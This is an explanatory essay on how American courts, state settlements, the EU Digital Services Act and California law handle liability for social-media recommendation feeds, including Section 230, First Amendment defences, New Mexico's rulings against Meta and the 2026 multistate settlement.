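In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel claimed that Facebook's algorithms had introduced Hamas supporters to one another and to the group's posts. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show to whom, and that Facebook did not lose its legal protection by using an algorithm that treated Hamas's posts like anyone else's. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed. He argued that when Facebook suggests a friend, it tells the user that they would like this person, and that this message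 comes from Facebook rather than from another user.

The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in 2023. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding and abetting the attack. The Court unanimously rejected the *Taamneh* claim and sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without interpreting Section 230, because the family's claim seemed likely to fail for the same reasons.

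Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Taamneh* that the recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", because they matched any post with any user likely to view it. Critics of recommenders complain about the same thing, but here it helped the companies. It is a reasonable defense against a claim of aiding and abetting, which requires someone to knowingly take part in a wrong, but it would be a poor defense against a claim of negligence. A shop that sells fireworks to customers of any age is careless, even if it isn't helping any particular child to start a fire.

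In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after trying to copy a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's For You page had shown her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect the company from claims based on it. The judges suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the video. Six months later, in *M.P. v. Meta*, a case brought by the daughter of a pastor who died in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, the federal appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 does cover Facebook's ranking.

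Many plaintiffs now try to avoid the question by suing over features. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court in San Francisco allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. The claim did not involve anyone else's post. In 2025, Nevada's supreme court let the state sue TikTok on the similar theory that the company had a duty to provide a reasonably safe app.

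The theory works well for a speed filter or a late-night notification but less well for a ranking, because an endless feed keeps people awake only if its content interests them. Both the content of the dieting videos and the system that shows the girl twenty of them a night harm her, and it is hard to say how much of the harm comes from each.

### Free speech, for and against

The companies' second defence is the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to restrict or compel speech. They argue that choosing and ordering posts resembles laying out a newspaper's front page, so if the state can't tell an editor which story to lead with, it can't tell Instagram which posts to show first. Users also have a right to receive information, and a rule that hides posts from them restricts that right.

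The Supreme Court accepted much of this in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, but that it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, asked whether an algorithm that gives each user whatever it predicts they will like expresses anything.

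The strongest argument against the companies is that a ranker's predictions don't express anyone's opinion. An editor can explain why a story leads the front page, but nobody at X holds the view that a particular user ought to see a particular post. The ranker's prediction that she will look at it for forty seconds is no more an opinion than a weather forecast is. However, people did express a judgement when they chose to subtract points for reports and to filter out gore, as did YouTube's managers when they decided to demote videos claiming that the Earth is flat. A feed is therefore partly expression and partly prediction, and a court that took the distinction seriously would have to examine the scoring formula term by term.

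Companies call the ranking their own speech under the First Amendment and other people's speech under Section 230. The court in *Anderson* relied on *Moody* to treat the ranking as the companies' own speech, but the two positions are more consistent than they look. A newspaper that prints readers' letters expresses something by choosing them, yet the letters are still other people's words. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to protect online services that make such choices, and if every expressive choice removed the protection, little would be left of it. Katzmann's narrower argument seems better to me than the one in *Anderson*, at least for suggestions of friends and accounts, where the platform supplies the connection itself and no user has asked to publish it.

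### The Buffalo ruling

A plaintiff who overcomes Section 230 and the First Amendment still has to prove the ordinary elements of a legal claim. The families of people killed in the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, lost on that ground. They had accused Meta, YouTube's owner Alphabet, Reddit and others of helping to radicalise the gunman through platforms designed to promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use.

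On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court voted four to three to uphold the dismissal of the four lawsuits. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, quotes the court's conclusion that the families had not shown the gunman's actions to be "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies designed and ran their platforms. The court dismissed the claims against several messaging apps and Amazon, which owns the service the gunman used to livestream the attack, for different reasons. The three dissenting judges would have let the case go forward, and pointed to the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" and wrote that his mental health had seriously degraded.

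According to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026), the ruling leaves questions about corporate liability and free expression unresolved. It also shows how much liability depends on what a company has to foresee. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that some of them will lose sleep because of its feed. A mass murder is far rarer, and it happens only if another person decides to kill. Courts have long been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime. The majority's reasoning is therefore less of an obstacle for a teenager who says the feed itself made her ill.

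### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won twice in 2026, first before a jury and then before a judge. The state didn't have to prove that Instagram had harmed any particular child.

The jury trial, which ended on 24 March, was about what Meta had told the public. Under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, jurors had to count the people under 18 in the state who would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The penalty punishes Meta for misleading people and doesn't depend on whether the ranking was badly designed.

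Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second part without a jury and ruled on 6 August. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community. The First Judicial District Court illustrates the idea with a polluted stream. Pollution that kills the fish in a navigable stream is a public nuisance because it takes away everyone's right to fish, but pollution isn't a public nuisance merely because it deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of water.

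Meta's lawyers compared the case to one against a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the existing harm, but may not demolish the factory, obstruct production or make the owner pay for illnesses the smoke didn't cause. Judge Biedscheid agreed with all of this, and the comparison shaped his ruling. He treated Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its goods, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

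Meta objected that other companies' platforms also harm teenagers, and the evidence supported this. More teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than use Instagram, and Snapchat is the main platform criminals use for sextortion. The judge replied that a polluter isn't excused because someone else also pollutes, and cited a California case in which a court held paint companies liable for lead paint even though others had sold it too. He also rejected the argument that New Mexico's teenagers already faced poverty, violence and other threats to their mental health, because someone who injures an unusually fragile person is still responsible for the injury.

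He took the other companies into account when he set the amount. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the $375 million.

| Purpose of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Running and evaluating the programmes | $9 million |

The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan that included new health centres. The judge cut it to five years and left out the buildings, because a longer plan would have made Meta pay for harms that don't exist yet.

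Section 230 did not protect Meta. Biedscheid found no binding precedent on the point, so he relied on *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and the Nevada ruling. In his view, the state wanted to hold Meta liable for the effects of its designs and features, not for what its users posted.

Later that autumn, a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that the case concerned Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, so it isn't relevant to recommendations.

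### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

Biedscheid found that algorithmic recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and draw users down "rabbit holes", but he did not order Meta to change the design of its algorithms.

He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He said they would also have interfered unreasonably with Meta's business, and would likely have violated the First Amendment and Section 230 because they would have directly changed how Meta displays content. He took a similar view of restricting autoplay and infinite scroll, noting that most of the industry uses these features and that restricting them for one company might push teenagers towards its competitors.

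The judge held Meta liable for its design despite Section 230, but the law helped prevent him from ordering Meta to change that design. The factory analogy makes this distinction easier to accept, since a court can charge a factory for its pollution without telling it how to run the furnace. But this distinction is hard to maintain for speech, because the Supreme Court has recognised since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that making someone pay for speech can suppress it as effectively as a ban. If the ranking is protected speech, Meta can argue that the $567 million is also unlawful; otherwise, the state can argue that the judge was too cautious.

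The state also faced a dilemma in wording its request. "Optimise for wellbeing" is too vague for a court to enforce. "Show no more than five dieting videos a night" is easy to check, but singling out a subject strengthens the free-speech objection. The state could avoid both problems by asking Meta to leave predicted viewing time out of the score for users under 18, or to keep a randomly chosen group on a chronological feed for a year and publish the results. Neither request mentions the subject of any post, and a court could check compliance with either, though the judge's worry about singling out one competitor would remain.

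One of Biedscheid's orders restricts the recommender itself. Meta may not recommend the account of any user under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to it. Biedscheid considered such recommendations the most significant source of harm from grooming and sextortion. The order extends the restriction Meta described for suspicious adults to all unconnected adults. An engineer could implement it as a filter that removes those accounts before the system scores anything. An aunt or a swimming coach can still find a teenager by searching for the teenager's name.

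The remaining orders mostly concern time and information. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must stop most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It must also limit their use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The limit would not affect someone who scrolls for two hours every night, but the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users, at 290 minutes a day or more, would have to cut their use by more than a third.

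A parent might fairly complain that the judge identified a cause of the harm and then ordered money mostly for treatment. He said that only legislators or regulators can impose rules on a whole industry. Meta's supporters can complain that nuisance law, which developed through disputes over smoke and sewage, gives a single judge great power over a service that people choose to use. The scientific dispute over how much harm social media causes also makes any exact sum hard to defend.

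Meta said after the ruling that it would appeal. Its obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

### One user's verdict in Los Angeles

A day after the New Mexico jury finished, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by one person, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the apps' design had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and it is now under appeal.

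Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but the case matters because it was a test for many others. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $12 billion. That is unlikely, because each would have to persuade a jury that the apps were a substantial cause of their own illness. New Mexico could rely on statistics about its young people as a whole, but those can't show whether the apps made a particular plaintiff ill.

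A verdict like this also doesn't show which features the companies need to change. The jury objected to the design as a whole, so the companies don't know whether they would have won if they had removed autoplay and kept the ranking.

### The settlement with the states

In August 2026, Meta settled a much larger case in the second week of its trial in Oakland, California. The states had accused the company of deceiving the public about risks, inducing compulsive use in minors and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

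News reports gave different sums, mostly because part of the payment is conditional. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* puts the minimum at $12.1 billion over ten years. Meta will pay about $5 billion more if its competitors adopt similar protections. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which is why some outlets reported $18 billion.

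Sources also differ on the number of states. JURIST counts 47, plus the District of Columbia and three territories, which matches the total of 51 attorneys general in the California Attorney General's announcement. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) mentions only 27, perhaps because many of the others were not in the federal case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the final judgment on 26 August, the day the parties announced the deal.

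*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) lists the settlement's main changes for users aged 13 to 17. Meta will limit them to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and, by default, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. It will also block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and improve how it estimates users' ages.

One term concerning ranking requires Meta to offer teenagers a chronological feed that isn't personalised. Teenagers can use it to avoid the ranking, but nothing in Calvert's list changes the weights in the personalised feed. Since few users change any setting, most teenagers will probably keep the personalised feed. The two-hour limit will affect more of them, because it applies to everyone and is stricter than New Mexico's.

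Meta pays the last $5 billion or so only if Google and TikTok each introduce similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks and pay about $5.3 billion into the same fund. This condition addresses Biedscheid's concern that restrictions on one company help its rivals, but it also lets Meta keep the $5 billion if either refuses.

Some critics of the deal think Meta is paying too little. The minimum is $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Others fear that stricter age checks will reduce users' privacy and anonymity. Calvert also reports the objection that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them, so the states used the threat of enormous penalties to get what they could not have enacted. This objection is serious, since the states were seeking roughly $200 billion. Still, Meta is rich and has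 excellent lawyers, and it chose to settle in the middle of a trial it might have won.

The privacy group EPIC said that more than Meta's settlement with the states would be needed to address the data practices behind the harm. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) also notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* likewise describes the judgment as closing the states' consumer-protection and child-privacy claims but leaving the personal-injury claims open.

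### Duties set in advance in Europe

American courts mostly decide who should pay for harm that has already happened. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, sets rules that companies must follow before any harm occurs, so enforcing it doesn't require proof that a feed injured a particular child.

All but the smallest platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use, why those criteria matter and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to minors, public health and people's mental wellbeing. The assessment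 must cover the recommender's design. The company must reduce any serious risk it finds, for example by changing the algorithm. Independent auditors check the work, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, as much as the minimum payment in the American settlement.

In Europe, companies have a duty to assess risks even if they would rather not know about them. In the version of the dieting case where the harm was foreseeable but nobody had looked for it, the company would have violated European law by failing to investigate, while an American court would have to decide whether it should have investigated.

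The duties are weaker in practice than on paper. Companies write their own assessments and pay their own auditors, and the law sets no threshold for how much lost sleep counts as a systemic risk. A feed without profiling also helps little if the app keeps switching users back to a profiled one. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users easily choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they reopened the app.

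The Commission has brought several cases over addictive design. In 2024 it investigated TikTok Lite, which rewarded users with points for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back. In February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's main app breaks the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had ignored warning signs such as how much time minors spend on the app at night, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings and can still reply or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

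The Commission opened a similar case against Meta in May 2024, covering compulsive use and rabbit holes. In January 2026 it widened an investigation of X to include the company's switch to a Grok-based recommender. The first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for ranking.

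If the Commission confirms its view of TikTok, it could require changes to the recommender itself, which Biedscheid thought he could not do. European law also protects free expression, but it allows more room to balance that right against others. Critics of the Digital Services Act worry that, because platforms must also assess risks to "civic discourse", a company that fears a large fine may demote lawful political posts to be safe. Enforcement is also slow. Two years passed between the opening of the main TikTok case and the preliminary findings.

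### California's law on feeds for minors

Several American states have also tried to set duties in advance. California's SB 976, signed in 2024, forbids companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, this is a feed that selects or orders users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The law exempts search results and posts from accounts the minor has asked to see, among other things. Until the end of 2026, it applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, a company must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before personalising the feed freely.

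NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the law violates the First Amendment. In September 2025 the federal appeals court in San Francisco let most of it stand, but not a rule on like counts. The judges reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade group couldn't settle the matter for all its members. Individual companies then brought their own cases. Meta (2025) sued California's attorney general, asking a federal court for a declaration and an injunction. A court may well decide the question left open in *Moody* in a case of this kind.

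The law is specific enough for a court to enforce because it restricts the information a feed may use and does not specify what the feed should achieve. But this means it does not separate helpful feeds from harmful ones. A ranking that used a teenager's survey answers to show her fewer videos she would later regret would probably count as an addictive feed, while a chronological feed full of dieting videos from accounts she follows would not.

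### Whom each route reaches

All these routes lead to the company.

| Route | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Injury lawsuit | Compensation for one person | Each plaintiff must prove the cause of their own harm |
| New Mexico's lawsuit | Penalties, treatment, notifications, time limits, recommendations of minors' accounts | The judge would not redesign the ranking |
| States' settlement | Whatever Meta accepts, for ten years | Teenagers must choose the unpersonalised feed |
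| Digital Services Act | Risk assessment and, potentially, the ranking itself | Slow, and vague about how much risk is too much |
| California's law | Whether minors get a personalised feed | Treats helpful and harmful personalisation alike |

Holding the company responsible is sensible, since it has the money and can change the product. But the executives who rejected a safer design may have left by the time the company is fined. Plaintiffs have tried to hold executives personally liable. In November 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims against Mark Zuckerberg personally in a group of lawsuits by families, because controlling a company is not enough to make someone liable for what it does. The plaintiffs would have needed to show that he took part in the wrongdoing himself.

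Regulators can come closer to holding individuals responsible by giving named people duties. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have a compliance officer who is independent of the product teams and reports directly to the board, though it doesn't make that person liable for a bad ranking. Britain's Online Safety Act goes a little further, because a senior manager can be prosecuted for failing to stop the company from withholding information that the regulator has demanded.

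No engineer was held liable in these cases for setting a weight. Engineers testified as witnesses, or lawyers read their reports and chat messages to the jury.
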